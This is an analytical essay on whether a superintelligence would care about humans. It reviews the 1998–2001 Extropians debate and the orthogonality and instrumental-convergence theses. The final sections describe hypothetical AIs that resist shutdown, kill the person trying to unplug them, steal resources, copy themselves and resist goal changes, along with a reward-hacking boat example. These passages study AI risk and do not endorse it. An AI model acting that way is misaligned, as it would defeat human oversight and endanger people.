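# Would a Superintelligence Care About Humans and Transhumans, and Is It Reasonable to Fear Our Successors?

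## The question, its three claims and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a mind that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, whether it ran on neurons or silicon. Philosophers, engineers and futurists have argued since at least the 1990s about what would happen to humans, and to the things humans want, once such a mind existed. In its simplest form, the disagreement is between people who say that a wiser mind will replace us and that this is no loss, and people who say that they want to live and that their children should live too.

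Real people have taken both sides. In *Re: IA vs. AI*, a message to a mailing list of technological optimists called the Extropians, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he did not care whether AIs replaced humans or uploaded them into computers. He left that decision to the first superintelligences, writing, "They know more than I do." He was answering Max More, who wanted to become something better rather than be superseded by it, and a contributor called den Otter, who wanted to experience the future himself and said he couldn't care less about offspring. Yudkowsky has since changed his mind radically, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). The disagreement has outlasted the list. According to press accounts collected in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans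 to digital life.

The two people may not contradict each other. One is talking about what would be good, or about who is in a position to know, while the other is talking about what he wants. It seems worth defining the terms before asking who is right.

### The terms

Bostrom (2003), in a question-and-answer guide for the World Transhumanist Association, counts an intellect as superintelligent if it far outperforms the ablest humans at almost everything, including scientific creativity, social skills and "general wisdom". He calls a human intellect running a thousand times faster on a computer a "weak" superintelligence, because it would still have familiar sorts of thoughts. A "strong" superintelligence would be qualitatively smarter. He points out that no amount of speeding up a dog's brain would give you the equivalent of a human intellect. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The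 Singularity*, suggests that a superintelligence is a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The phrase "general wisdom" in his list is somewhat suspect. If wisdom includes knowing what is worth wanting, then a superintelligence is wise about values by definition, which settles much of the dispute in advance. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence more narrowly, as roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. This definition is a better starting point because it leaves open what the mind is trying to achieve.

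A **transhuman** is a person enhanced well beyond present human limits who is still continuous with a human life. An example would be a woman of 160 whose implants give her a flawless memory and who still remembers her first school. In his guide, Bostrom describes transhumans as an intermediate form between humans and posthumans, and he finds the concept too vague to settle whether people with modern medicine and computers already qualify.

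A **posthuman** is a being that descends from humans or was made by them, but is not human in body or mind. It could be a biological person changed profoundly by a long series of small augmentations, or an AI with no biological past. The term applies even if humans still exist.

An **upload** is a human mind that someone has copied or moved into a computer. Engineers might scan the connections of a brain and run the same computations electronically, or they might replace neurons one at a time with artificial parts until nothing biological remains. Philosophers disagree about under what conditions a person survives a scan that destroys the brain. If the scan leaves the brain intact, the original person and the upload could both claim the same marriage and the same house.

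These categories overlap. An upload that runs fast and improves itself is both a posthuman and a superintelligence, and it may remember a human life. A machine that engineers wrote from scratch can also be both, but it would have no such memories. In *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, den Otter (1998) was wary of AIs and wanted people to reach superintelligence by gradually uploading and augmenting humans instead.

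A **successor** is any being or population that takes over from present humans in deciding the future. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2013), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, use the phrase "intellectual successors" for machines, but ordinary grandchildren are successors too. The economist Robin Hanson, whose view they discuss, makes the same comparison, arguing that old and new generations already compete for resources and that the values of the young win out as the old die.

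In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen explain final value as the value a thing has "for its own sake" and not for the sake of something else. Similarly, a **final goal** is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an **instrumental goal** is something it wants only because it helps to reach a final goal. A commuter may want the train to run on time only so that she can get home to her family, but want to be with her family for its own sake. Bostrom imagines stranger final goals for machines, such as an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely.

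The distinction matters for survival. Humans often seem to value survival partly for its own sake. A sand-counting machine might try just as hard to survive, but only because it couldn't count sand if it were switched off. If it could hand the counting to an exact duplicate, it might not object to being switched off.

A superintelligence cares about humans, in the sense used here, if their welfare or existence is among its final goals. A system that feeds people only for as long as it needs their labour does not care about them in this sense. The definition leaves open whether the system has feelings. Muehlhauser and Bostrom note that a lack of consciousness would not prevent machines from steering the future towards their goals. Chalmers adopts talk of an AI's "values" as a working assumption, though he concedes that it may be a sort of anthropomorphism.

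The last term is **moral realism**. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026) compares the claim that Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. Both purport to report a fact. Moral realists think that moral claims do purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Some accounts add that these facts do not depend on human thought and practice. This stronger version, on which some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, is the one that matters for superintelligence. If it is correct, every person alive could be wrong about what is worth wanting, and a better mind might discover that.

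### The three claims

The person who says that replacement is no loss usually relies on two claims, and the person who wants to live relies on another.

- **The irrelevance claim:** once a superintelligence exists, human preferences may no longer matter.
- **The improvement claim:** a superintelligence would simply be humanity improved.
- **The biology claim:** biological motives, such as the wish to stay alive and the love of one's children, shape what humans can rationally value, so people may reasonably fear a replacement even if it is in some way better than they are.

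People often hold the irrelevance claim and the improvement claim together, but the two are hard to reconcile. If the new mind is an improved version of humanity, we would expect many human preferences to survive in it, and those preferences would then matter a lot. Someone who holds both claims needs to explain which parts of humanity carry over and why its preferences do not.

The improvement claim also depends on the kind of successor. It has some plausibility for an enhanced upload. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom allows that such a mind might inherit the motivations of the person it came from, though he warns that uploading or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. It is hard to see what the claim could mean for the sand-counter beyond the fact that humans built it.

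The biology claim combines a fact about where human motives come from with a conclusion about what it is rational to value. People can accept the fact and still disagree about the conclusion. For example, natural selection made us fear death, which might be a reason to respect the fear or a reason to distrust it.

### What "irrelevant" could mean

On the **causal reading**, human preferences will have no effect on what happens. Muehlhauser and Bostrom compare our position with that of chimpanzees, who cannot negotiate with humans. In a 1993 exchange with the writer Mark Dery, quoted in *The Extropian Creed*, the roboticist Hans Moravec called the socioeconomic implications of his robots largely irrelevant because, whatever people did, they would fall behind like the second stage of a rocket.

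On the **epistemic reading**, a better mind will correct human preferences. Yudkowsky had this in mind in 1999 when he declined to second-guess superintelligences. Muehlhauser and Bostrom give a historical example that lends the idea some support. Suppose the ancient Greeks had built machines that took control of the future, and had made Greek values the machines' final goal. Most people now would think the result a tragedy, because the Greeks accepted slavery, and present values are presumably also far from perfect. But Muehlhauser and Bostrom do not recommend that machines ignore what humans want. They point to a proposal in which machines would start from existing human values and work out what humans would value if they knew more and were wiser.

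On the **normative reading**, human preferences have never had any authority. The fact that you want something has never been a reason for anyone, human or machine, to let you have it. Whether this is true doesn't depend on the arrival of a superintelligence.

Each of these can hold without the others. Suppose a superintelligence arrives on an island whose people want nobody to disturb their old burial ground.

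In one version of the story, the machine cares only about its sand count, needs flat land for solar panels, and bulldozes the graves. The islanders' preference has no effect, but they have made no mistake for a wiser mind to correct. Most people would also say something wrong has happened, which makes sense only if the preference has some authority. So the causal reading is true here and the other two are false.

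In another version of the story, the machine does whatever the islanders ask. It tells them that the burial ground is poisoning their well, and they decide to move the graves. A better mind has corrected a preference, so the epistemic reading holds. But the islanders' wishes still had power, because the machine waited for their decision. Those wishes also kept their authority, because the correction appealed to something else the islanders wanted, which was healthy children.

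In another case, nobody's wishes ever give anyone a reason to do anything, and there are no moral facts to discover. The machine's builders happen to have designed it to carry out human wishes, so it leaves the graves alone for as long as the islanders like. Their preference determines what happens, and a wiser mind has no mistake to correct, but on the normative reading the preference never had any authority.

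An argument for one reading doesn't automatically support another. Moravec's rocket is at most an argument for the causal reading. It doesn't show that people's unhappy lives are beneath notice, though readers can easily come away feeling that it does. It is wrong to torture chimpanzees, for example, even though they can't negotiate with us.

### Prediction, evaluation and fear

"Will a superintelligence care about humans?" is a predictive question. "Would it be bad if one replaced us?" is an evaluative one. "Is it reasonable for people alive now to be afraid?" is a practical question, and its answer depends on the answers to the first two, but it is not the same question as either.

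What a superintelligence would do and whether that would be good are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. Bostrom's 2012 paper argues that whether a system's behaviour would count as rational or morally justifiable should not distract from the question of what the system would do. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate any mind that fully grasped them, a machine could plan superbly without being able to grasp them, so moral realism alone predicts very little about its behaviour. Similarly, a confident forecast that machines will replace humans does not establish whether we should welcome the replacement.

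The evaluative question has a further ambiguity, which Chalmers addresses by separating two questions. One can ask how good a future would be "for me and for those that I care about", or how good it is, from a relatively neutral standpoint, that such a future comes about. He thinks the wholesale replacement of humans by nonhuman systems would plausibly be bad in the personal sense, while there is a case that it would be good in the neutral sense, at least if the value of lives depends on their intelligence and complexity. That case relies heavily on the condition about value, which many people would reject. But if Chalmers is even roughly right, the two people from the beginning could both be correct, one about the neutral value of the future and the other about what it holds for him and his children.

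Answering the evaluative question does not settle the practical one. *Should The Future Be Human?* imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. The essay bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans, and it bases this on rights to life, liberty and property, not on humans being the finer species. Fear, unlike evaluation, also depends on probability. It is reasonable to worry about a house fire that will most likely never happen, and someone who thinks a hostile superintelligence unlikely may still have good reason to worry about one.

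Different evidence bears on each question. The evidence on the prediction consists of theoretical arguments about how intelligence relates to goals and the recorded behaviour of present AI systems, which may differ a great deal from a superintelligence. The evaluation depends mostly on philosophical argument, since no test of a machine can measure whether a world without humans would be worse. A record of an old debate can show which positions people found natural and what influenced them, but not who was right.

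Surveys can show what people want for the future, which matters to the practical question because what someone stands to lose depends partly on what they value. The same answers are evidence about what would be good only if human preferences have some authority, and a person who accepts the normative reading will say they have none.

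## The dispute on the Extropians mailing list, 1998 to 2001

The Extropians were a loose movement of people who expected technology to end ageing, death and most other limits on human life, and they argued about the details on an email list. McClellan (1995) reported in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper the Observer, that they also wanted to travel through space and time and to privatise the oceans and the air. In Los Angeles, he talked to a young man about the body the man wanted after uploading. According to *The Extropian Creed*, Max More, who led the movement, had a doctorate in philosophy and was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, a US firm that freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them.

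The list also attracted academics and novelists. A selection of September 1998 posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) includes two from Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer whose idea of a "Singularity" they were discussing. On the list, the word meant roughly the moment when greater-than-human minds arrive and humans lose control of events. Besides More, the main people in the dispute over replacement were Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was trying to design an AI that could improve itself; Nick Bostrom, then in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics; Paul Hughes; and den Otter, whose stated goal was infinite existence under the best possible conditions.

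In the list's archive, we can see which premises each conclusion needed and which ones participants gave up, because the messages are dated, the participants answered each other line by line, and several of them conceded points in public. Their views are almost no evidence of what most people want, since they were a very odd sample of humanity. None of them had ever seen a superintelligence either.

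### Deferring to a wiser mind

Yudkowsky's argument began with moral realism. He wrote that moral questions have "unique, observer-independent answers" (Yudkowsky 1998). Bostrom quoted and attacked his second premise: "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you."

The second premise needs support because most people think they know at least some of what is right. In a message to Hughes, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that natural selection had shaped human goals to produce the results it favored, and that someone who puts survival first is "embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". He thought that human goals corresponded to something real, much as the things we see usually correspond to physical objects, and that choosing the wrong goal was like hallucinating.

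The third premise was that a superintelligence was more likely to find the answers. Yudkowsky argued in August 1999 that humans had tried and failed to work out the meaning of life, that a greater mind had a better chance, and that this difference was enough for him to make a choice. It followed that people should build such a mind and let it decide. Yudkowsky said he would act against anyone who programmed the first AIs to exterminate humanity, and equally against anyone who advocated human survival at all costs.

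In a passage that den Otter quoted in September 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that he was still sure superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure that their ethics would stop them from taking humans apart for spare atoms. He was willing to accept a painful death for himself, for those he loved and for everyone else. He pointed out that every earlier generation had died, and asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater.

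This is a very pure form of the epistemic reading of irrelevance, since correcting human wishes might mean concluding that humans should not exist.

Yudkowsky had a fallback in case moral realism was false. He told Hughes that if there were no real answers, then his own were as good as anyone's. So he seemed to think that deferring to the machine risked nothing, because either there was a truth for it to find or nothing mattered enough to lose. The second half of this is doubtful, since a mother who wants her children to grow up loses something if a machine kills them, whether or not there are observer-independent moral facts. Another member of the list, Fabulich, rejected both moral realism and the claim that life would be meaningless without it. The view that nothing would be lost assumes that wants count for nothing unless an objective morality backs them. That assumption is the normative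 reading of irrelevance, and it needs its own argument.

Yudkowsky also had a practical argument that did not depend on this moral philosophy. He expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves, to give a single person the power to destroy the world. In estimates that den Otter quoted in March 1999, he put humanity's chance of survival at no more than 30 per cent. His realistic dates were before 2015 for a nanotechnological war, 2020 for an AI that improved itself into a superintelligence, and 2040 for uploading. If those dates were right, AI was the only desirable technology that could arrive even close to soon enough. The argument depended on these forecasts, and 2015 passed without a nanotechnological war.

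### From knowing more to doing right

Although Yudkowsky was willing to obey superintelligences, he put the probability that they would be benevolent at only 50 per cent. He said that some days it felt like 10, 30 or 70 per cent, so you might as well call it a coin flip. He was confident that humans would be like bugs to such minds, and that the minds would lack the emotions that make people cooperate. He thought AI was humanity's best chance of survival even if the probability of benevolence was only 10 per cent.

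The coin flip was about whether superintelligences would be nice to us, which is different from whether they would do what is right. On his view, a machine that killed everyone might be acting correctly. This creates a problem for deferring to a superintelligence. If one began to dismantle cities, the people living there could not tell whether it had discovered that this was morally required or only wanted the sand in the concrete.

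We often defer to people who know more than we do, but usually because we also have some reason to think they are on our side. A chess grandmaster knows far more than I do about which move I should make next, but I would be foolish to ask her if she is my opponent.

In remarks that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in his answer, Bostrom said he was not at all certain that being superintelligent implied being moral. Some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he saw no reason why this should stop being possible above a certain threshold of intelligence. He was prepared to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise what was good, but he treated whether it would want to act on that knowledge as a separate question. The general claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently later became known as the orthogonality thesis.

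Yudkowsky had already partly conceded the point. He wrote that if superintelligences were not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out without trying it, which is alarming because nobody could repeat the experiment.

Yudkowsky offered a reason for expecting the experiment to go well. He argued that a mind could start with no goals, as long as it could choose between options and assumed that some were probably better than others. It would then do whatever it concluded was best. He thought altruism, in this sense of acting on the truth about what is right, was the default state of intelligence, and selfishness was extra machinery that someone would have to add.

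That might be true of a mind that someone deliberately built that way and gave no other goals, but we can infer very little from it about minds in general. Fabulich objected that a superintelligence would have its own trajectory and would judge any proposed correction from within it. A mind can adopt rules for breaking its own rules, but then it is only following different rules. As Fabulich (1998) put it, being superintelligent does not make a mind transcendent. Hughes doubted even the first step, that more processing speed and complexity would necessarily produce something wiser.

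### The people who wanted to live

Bostrom's most direct attack was on the premise that nobody knows anything about morality. He argued that we may not know the moral facts in detail or with certainty, but that probably everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people already know some simple moral truths, they might also know that it is better for those now alive to survive. He felt pretty sure that if postponing the Singularity by one year would dramatically increase everyone's chance of living through it, the right thing to do would be to wait. Bostrom (1998) said he was not claiming that there are objective truths in ethics, only that this would be one of them if there are.

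Yudkowsky replied that he did not know that torture for fun was wrong, though he was at least 90 per cent sure that it was not right and would "cheerfully shoot such a torturer". Bostrom had suggested that it hardly matters if human morality is an arbitrary product of evolution, but Yudkowsky feared that human morality was worse than arbitrary. He said that someone five hundred years ago could have defended the flat earth in the same way, by arguing that "real" and "true" are only words in a human language. He admitted that his whole argument would fail if the premise about moral ignorance was false.

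Bostrom's argument seems stronger. If 90 per cent confidence is enough to shoot a torturer, then Yudkowsky knew enough about morality to act on it in at least one case, and it is hard to see why the case of killing six billion people who want to live should be much less clear. Yudkowsky answered that ends could not justify means for any being short of a superintelligence, but that he would not hold himself responsible for what an *ethical* superintelligence did, even if he had built it and predicted its actions. This answer assumes that the superintelligence would be ethical, which Bostrom doubted.

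A few days later, Bostrom (1998) disagreed with Yudkowsky's claim that making sure AIs were kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing little children to death. He argued that even if it were slightly immoral to place a premium on human survival, people should do it "simply because we want to survive". He thought it was too much to ask people to engineer their own martyrdom in cold blood, and that the universe had enough resources to keep a few inefficient humans. He also described kindness to humans as a moral insurance policy, in case human life turned out to have great value.

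The insurance argument should appeal to someone as uncertain as Yudkowsky claimed to be. If you don't know whether human life is valuable, destroying all of it is a mistake you can't undo. He could answer that a superintelligence would know and so avoid the mistake, but this again requires the machine to act on what it knows.

Yudkowsky's best objection was that kindness is hard to write down. He warned, in a passage Bostrom quoted, that an overly rigid definition of "human" could condemn people to live for trillions of years while the machine prohibited them from uploading or even relieving their boredom. Bostrom thought the risk slim, and suggested a clause that would let humans or their descendants democratically overrule the other rules. He wanted to choose the machines' values so well that they would not want to hurt anyone, since people who do not want to commit crimes need no police.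 The objection is serious, and Bostrom passed over it rather quickly, but it is an argument for specifying values carefully and doesn't show that a machine without specified values would be safer.

Den Otter cared much less about the philosophy. He wrote that seeking to live and prosper was always a good decision, if only because it gave him time to think about such questions, and that if objective morality told him to die it could "go and kiss my ass". He expected superintelligences to be hostile because he expected them to be rational. He said that we hardly respect ants, and that a superintelligence would have no use for the altruism evolution gave weak, dependent creatures. It could supply its own company and build whatever computers it lacked, so peers would be worth nothing to it. Since they might also have conflicting goals and would use up resources, he concluded that their value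 would be negative.

More found this puzzling. By the same reasoning, he said, we should keep children ignorant so that they cannot compete with us. He regarded the rise of Africa as a massive contribution to the world's output of ideas, goods and services, and he thought a superintelligence could likewise trade with uploaded humans. Den Otter replied that societies and economies are for the weak and limited. More's analogy depends on whether humans would have anything to offer, and den Otter may be right that they wouldn't. Even then, den Otter's conclusion follows only if the machine wants control or survival above everything else.

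More nonetheless agreed that some superintelligences might want to wipe out humans, and that it was better to face such superintelligences from a position of strength. Both men favoured enhancing humans over building independent AIs, which fitted More's wish to become something better himself.

Yudkowsky quickly pointed out a problem with the enhancement plan. If rational superintelligences eliminate their competitors, the first human to become one will eliminate everyone else. Each person would start with a one-in-six-billion chance of being first and a motive to sabotage the others, a situation he called a snake-pit. Den Otter had more or less accepted this already, since he regarded any superintelligence other than himself as an unacceptable threat. His policy is coherent from his own point of view, but it gives everyone else no reason to help him and some reason to stop him.

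Hughes's objection was more personal than strategic. He had no interest in a Singularity that ended his existence. He would rather pursue perfection as an individual, even if the quest were long and futile, than dissolve into a collective. His example was the Borg, an alien civilisation in *Star Trek* that is far ahead of us technologically and absorbs other species into a single mind as it seeks perfection. He asked whether Yudkowsky would let the Borg assimilate him if they arrived today, or continue on his present path.

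The Borg are a good example because they know more and can do more than we can, yet viewers do not conclude that they are right. Yudkowsky's argument had not separated knowledge and ability from being right. Hughes added a weaker argument, that he should put his own awareness first because he was more certain of it than of any Singularity. Yudkowsky answered that this confused certainty with desire. He was more certain that the Second World War had happened than that superintelligence was possible, but nobody would take that as a reason to prefer the war.

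### Survival as a means and as an end

Den Otter had claimed that survival is a prerequisite for everything else, and that a rational mind must therefore be selfish. Yudkowsky restated the first claim as a formula: for all goals G, survival is a subgoal of G. In this report's terms, survival would be an instrumental goal for every possible agent.

The formula is false. Yudkowsky's counterexample was someone who wants to maximize the sum of human pleasure and dies in a raid on the headquarters of a group that opposes it. A more familiar example is a father who drowns while pushing his daughter onto the riverbank. He achieves his goal of saving her without surviving himself.

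Yudkowsky accused den Otter of moving from one claim about survival to stronger ones. Survival helps with most goals, but in Yudkowsky's account den Otter treated it as helping with all of them, then as an end in itself, then as the only possible end in itself, and finally dismissed everything else as irrational. None of these steps follows from the one before. Money is also useful for nearly everything, but few people conclude that it is the only thing worth wanting.

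In the same exchange den Otter conceded that survival was, strictly speaking, an "auxiliary goal", though one that an agent must always include. By March 2000 den Otter was describing survival for its own sake as "rather pointless". So Yudkowsky won the logical point, which matters for prediction because a machine that wants to survive only as a means to another goal has no general reason to destroy humans. Whether it has a reason depends on that other goal. Yudkowsky observed that if the machine's goal is to protect people, it would make no sense for it to destroy them as a possible threat to that goal.

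Yudkowsky made a stronger claim, that selfishness as an end in itself is insane. He argued that a goal gives you a reason to increase the power of any agent who shares it, but no special reason to increase your own. He would not mind if AIs exterminated him, provided they shared his final goals and no longer needed him to reach them.

This works for goals like "maximize human pleasure", where it doesn't matter who does the maximizing. But den Otter wanted to feel the glory of ascension personally, which no other agent could do for him. He said it was irrelevant that an outside observer would see no difference between him and someone else. Yudkowsky objected that such goals violate Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler hypothesis. But Occam's razor is a rule about what to believe. A woman who wants to see her own daughter grow up isn't proposing an overcomplicated theory,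 and it's not obvious what it would mean for her to want something simpler.

The failure of den Otter's derivation therefore doesn't refute his goal. A final goal doesn't need to be derived from anything else, and one that was would be instrumental. Yudkowsky nearly acknowledged this when he said that, if final goals are arbitrary, his were as rational as den Otter's. On the same assumption, den Otter's were as rational as his. In March 2000 den Otter called altruism a product of evolution and at least as arbitrary as selfishness. Yudkowsky agreed that both were evolved adaptations, and said that altruism was "inertia" unless an objective morality turned out to support it. They did not settle the larger philosophical question of whether an evolutionary origin discredits a value.

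### The particle sum

In March 2000, Yudkowsky tried to win den Otter over without asking him to be less selfish. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he proposed an AI that he called a Sysop, after the system operators who ran computer networks. It would offer everyone the chance to upload and improve themselves, and prevent them from harming each other, much as an operating system stops one program from crashing another.

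Den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop and pointed out an apparent inconsistency. Yudkowsky had said that only a superintelligence could discover what was right, yet building a machine that forbade harm assumed that he already knew. Yudkowsky answered that the instructions were only suggestions, a default that would make humans as happy as possible if the machine found no objective morality. If it did find one, that morality would replace the default, and the machine might then stop protecting humans. Yudkowsky said that if he and den Otter were superintelligences, and an objective third mind decided that they needed killing, they would agree and commit suicide.

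Yudkowsky argued for accepting the offer by comparing the odds of survival. He described two boxes, one with a 30 per cent chance of survival, which stood for the Sysop, and one with a 0.1 per cent chance, which stood for uploading without a Sysop. When den Otter asked where the figures came from, Yudkowsky said he had pulled the 30 per cent "out of thin air". He got the 0.1 per cent by supposing that a thousand people would upload and fight until only one remained.

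Three days later Yudkowsky defended a range of 10 to 70 per cent for the Sysop. He thought a figure above 70 was unjustifiable because so much is unknowable and because of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of older civilisations. A figure below 10 would require showing that either of two obstacles, or the two combined, was more than 90 per cent likely: that superintelligences adopt hostile goals from some external source, or that nobody can build a mind with stable goals of the designer's choosing. He thought nobody knew enough to claim that.

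His lower limit is less secure than it looks. If each obstacle is 70 per cent likely and they are independent, the chance of escaping both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. Someone could give 70 per cent to each without definite knowledge about anything. Den Otter still accepted the range as "reasonable enough", though he remarked that if surgery had such odds, you would want your cryonics organisation standing by at the hospital.

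Yudkowsky then expressed the choice as a gamble for particles to compute with. These are his figures, with the expected number of particles worked out by multiplying each chance by its prize:

| | Chance of success | Particles if it succeeds | Expected particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (the Sysop) | 10% to 70% | 10^47 | 10^46 to 7 × 10^46 |
| Uploading | 0.0000001% to 0.1% | 10^56 | 10^47 to 10^53 |

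He meant this to favour the Sysop, but counted this way it favours uploading. Even the worst case for uploading, 10^47, is greater than the best case for AI, 7 × 10^46. Uploading's best case is ahead of AI's worst by a factor of ten million. He also gave a version that included the rest of the galaxy, with 10^58 particles against 10^67, but this multiplies both prizes by the same amount and leaves the comparison unchanged.

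Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires the premise that value levels off as resources grow. Across his ranges, AI is between 100 times and 700 million times as likely to succeed as uploading, but the prize for uploading, measured in particles, is a billion times larger. AI is therefore the better choice throughout those ranges only if a billion times as many particles would be less than 100 times as good. His earlier figures of 30 and 0.1 per cent raise that threshold to 300 times.

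He held this premise, although he left it out of the calculation. Five days earlier, Yudkowsky had told den Otter that a thousand times more mass would not bring a thousand times more fun. He had also asked whether den Otter would prefer a guaranteed one six-billionth of the Solar System or a one-in-six-billion chance of all of it. The expected mass is the same, so someone who cares only about mass should be indifferent. In a reply that Yudkowsky quoted, den Otter said he would take the guaranteed share, "of course", though he complained that the odds in the example were unrealistically bad.

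His choice suggests that for den Otter too, extra resources added little value beyond some point. This is plausible for a person who wants to live indefinitely in comfort, since a six-billionth of the Solar System is still an enormous amount of matter. The smaller prize in the table is presumably one person's share, rounded. If so, an altruist has no reason to be tempted by the larger prize, because the Sysop would also use the whole Solar System, but for everyone.

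Den Otter replied that he was worried about controlling threats, not about particles, and would rather fight a thousand peers than one massively superior mind. He also rejected the 0.1 per cent figure, arguing that uploads would not be stupid and could threaten each other with mutual destruction and make a deal, as nuclear powers had. He thought their odds were more like 10 to 70 per cent. If he was right, uploading would offer the larger prize at similar odds, and the flattening of value would no longer support Yudkowsky's conclusion.

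Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether a group of people could become superintelligent together. Yudkowsky gave a balance of power between established superintelligences a 20 to 40 per cent chance of being stable, but he denied that anyone could reach that point. He argued that self-improvement accelerates, so the first person to start rewriting his own mind would leave the others behind. He added that if a person could keep any of his original motives through this process, then it must have been possible all along to build a Sysop with stable goals. This is a good argument against trusting uploads more than AIs, but it would hardly have reassured den Otter, since it is just as good a reason to distrust both.

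### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In January 2001 another member of the list wrote that Yudkowsky had said many times that humanity's ultimate fate did not matter, provided it survived long enough to create a superintelligence. A third member objected that Yudkowsky surely did care about people living now. Yudkowsky thanked the second man for putting it better than he had himself, and listed what he had changed his mind about. He had moved his "default assumption" from objective morality to Friendly AI, his term for AI designed to be good to humans. He had come to think that extra effort could be necessary to create a friendly superintelligence, and that individuals would be able to opt out of the Singularity. He had also brought his forecast for the Singularity forward from 2025 to 2008.

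His views in the archive changed gradually. In December 1998 he thought it would be immoral to make sure that AIs were kind. In August 1999 he still opposed anyone who would design AIs to preserve humanity no matter what. By March 2000 he was writing default instructions to protect people, though an objective morality could override them. In the 2001 post he made friendliness the starting assumption.

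Yudkowsky also listed beliefs that he said had not changed since he first heard the word "Singularity", including that there was no conflict of interest between humanity and the Singularity. This is difficult to reconcile with his older messages. In 1998 he had been willing to accept that simple efficiency might require our erasure, and in 1999 he had written that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived. There is slightly more support for his claim that stopping the 150,000 deaths a day had always been a primary motive. He had mentioned that figure to Bostrom in December 1998 and said that he would like his grandparents to make it. But in the same message he said that he did not morally care when the Singularity happened, as long as it was within the next thousand years or so.

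A change of mind is only weak evidence that the earlier view was wrong, even when the person knew that view better than anyone. Yudkowsky's 2001 post gives no argument for his new position, so the case against deference has to rest on the gap between knowing and acting. Still, it is notable that this was the part he revised. In 1998 he had expected machines more intelligent than humans to ensure for themselves that they used their intelligence well. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which he later wrote with his old opponent Bostrom, ends with the problem of how to ensure that such machines use their intelligence "for good rather than ill".

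## Arguments about what a superintelligence would care about

In a 1998 mailing list post, Bostrom doubted that a superintelligent mind would have to be good. By 2012 he had developed this doubt into the first of two theses that later writers mostly build on or attack. The first is about which goals a superintelligence could have, and the second is about what it would probably do whatever its goals were. Together they form the main argument for the causal reading of irrelevance, which holds that human preferences will have no effect on what happens.

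### Intelligence and final goals

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A few combinations may be impossible. A system with very low intelligence might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The main reason to believe the thesis is that planning works the same way whatever the goal. A program that finds the quickest route to a hospital can also find the quickest route to a casino, and improving its search algorithm doesn't make it more likely to choose the hospital. Bostrom also cites David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything and still want only to count grains of sand. The thesis could survive even if Hume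 was wrong, because a machine might have a desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would motivate it.

Engineers' experience with existing machines is also some evidence. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, a formula called a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that engineers can train a system to excel at more or less any reward function, including a silly one. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) describes an AI that was supposed to race a boat but scored more by circling the same three targets forever, crashing into other boats and catching fire as it did so. Dung concedes that nobody knows whether an arbitrary reward function could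 produce skill at the full range of real-world tasks. If it couldn't, broad intelligence would put some limits on goals.

Müller and Cannon argue that a mind better than ours at everything else should also be better at assessing whether its goals are sensible, so it should notice that making paperclips forever is not worthwhile. Dung replies that they confuse an ability with a motive. His paperclip-maker might write better ethics papers than any human, but it would judge any new goal by its current one, and so would reject a better goal because adopting it would mean fewer paperclips.

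The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so that it would be hard to remove the second without damaging the first. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. As Dung says, this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible. But if Railton is right, the thesis is true but not very interesting, because the superintelligences people build would tend to be decent. The evidence from psychopaths is rather weak, since they have human brains and a machine may not learn the way humans do.

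The orthogonality thesis is equally compatible with a superintelligence that loves humans and one whose goal is to count grains of sand. Bostrom notes that it implies nothing about how hard it would be to give a machine a particular goal, although he suspects it would be easier to build a machine that calculates pi than one that values human welfare. So the thesis refutes the claim that a superintelligence must care about us, but it doesn't show that one won't. To get any further, we need to know what a superintelligence that didn't care about us would do.

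### Goals that help with almost anything

In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that even a chess robot, if sufficiently intelligent, would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

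*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) sets out the reasoning more fully, using a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games once it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so. It would like money for chess books and tutors, and more computing power for its search, and it could steal either. If someone tried to make it value checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess.

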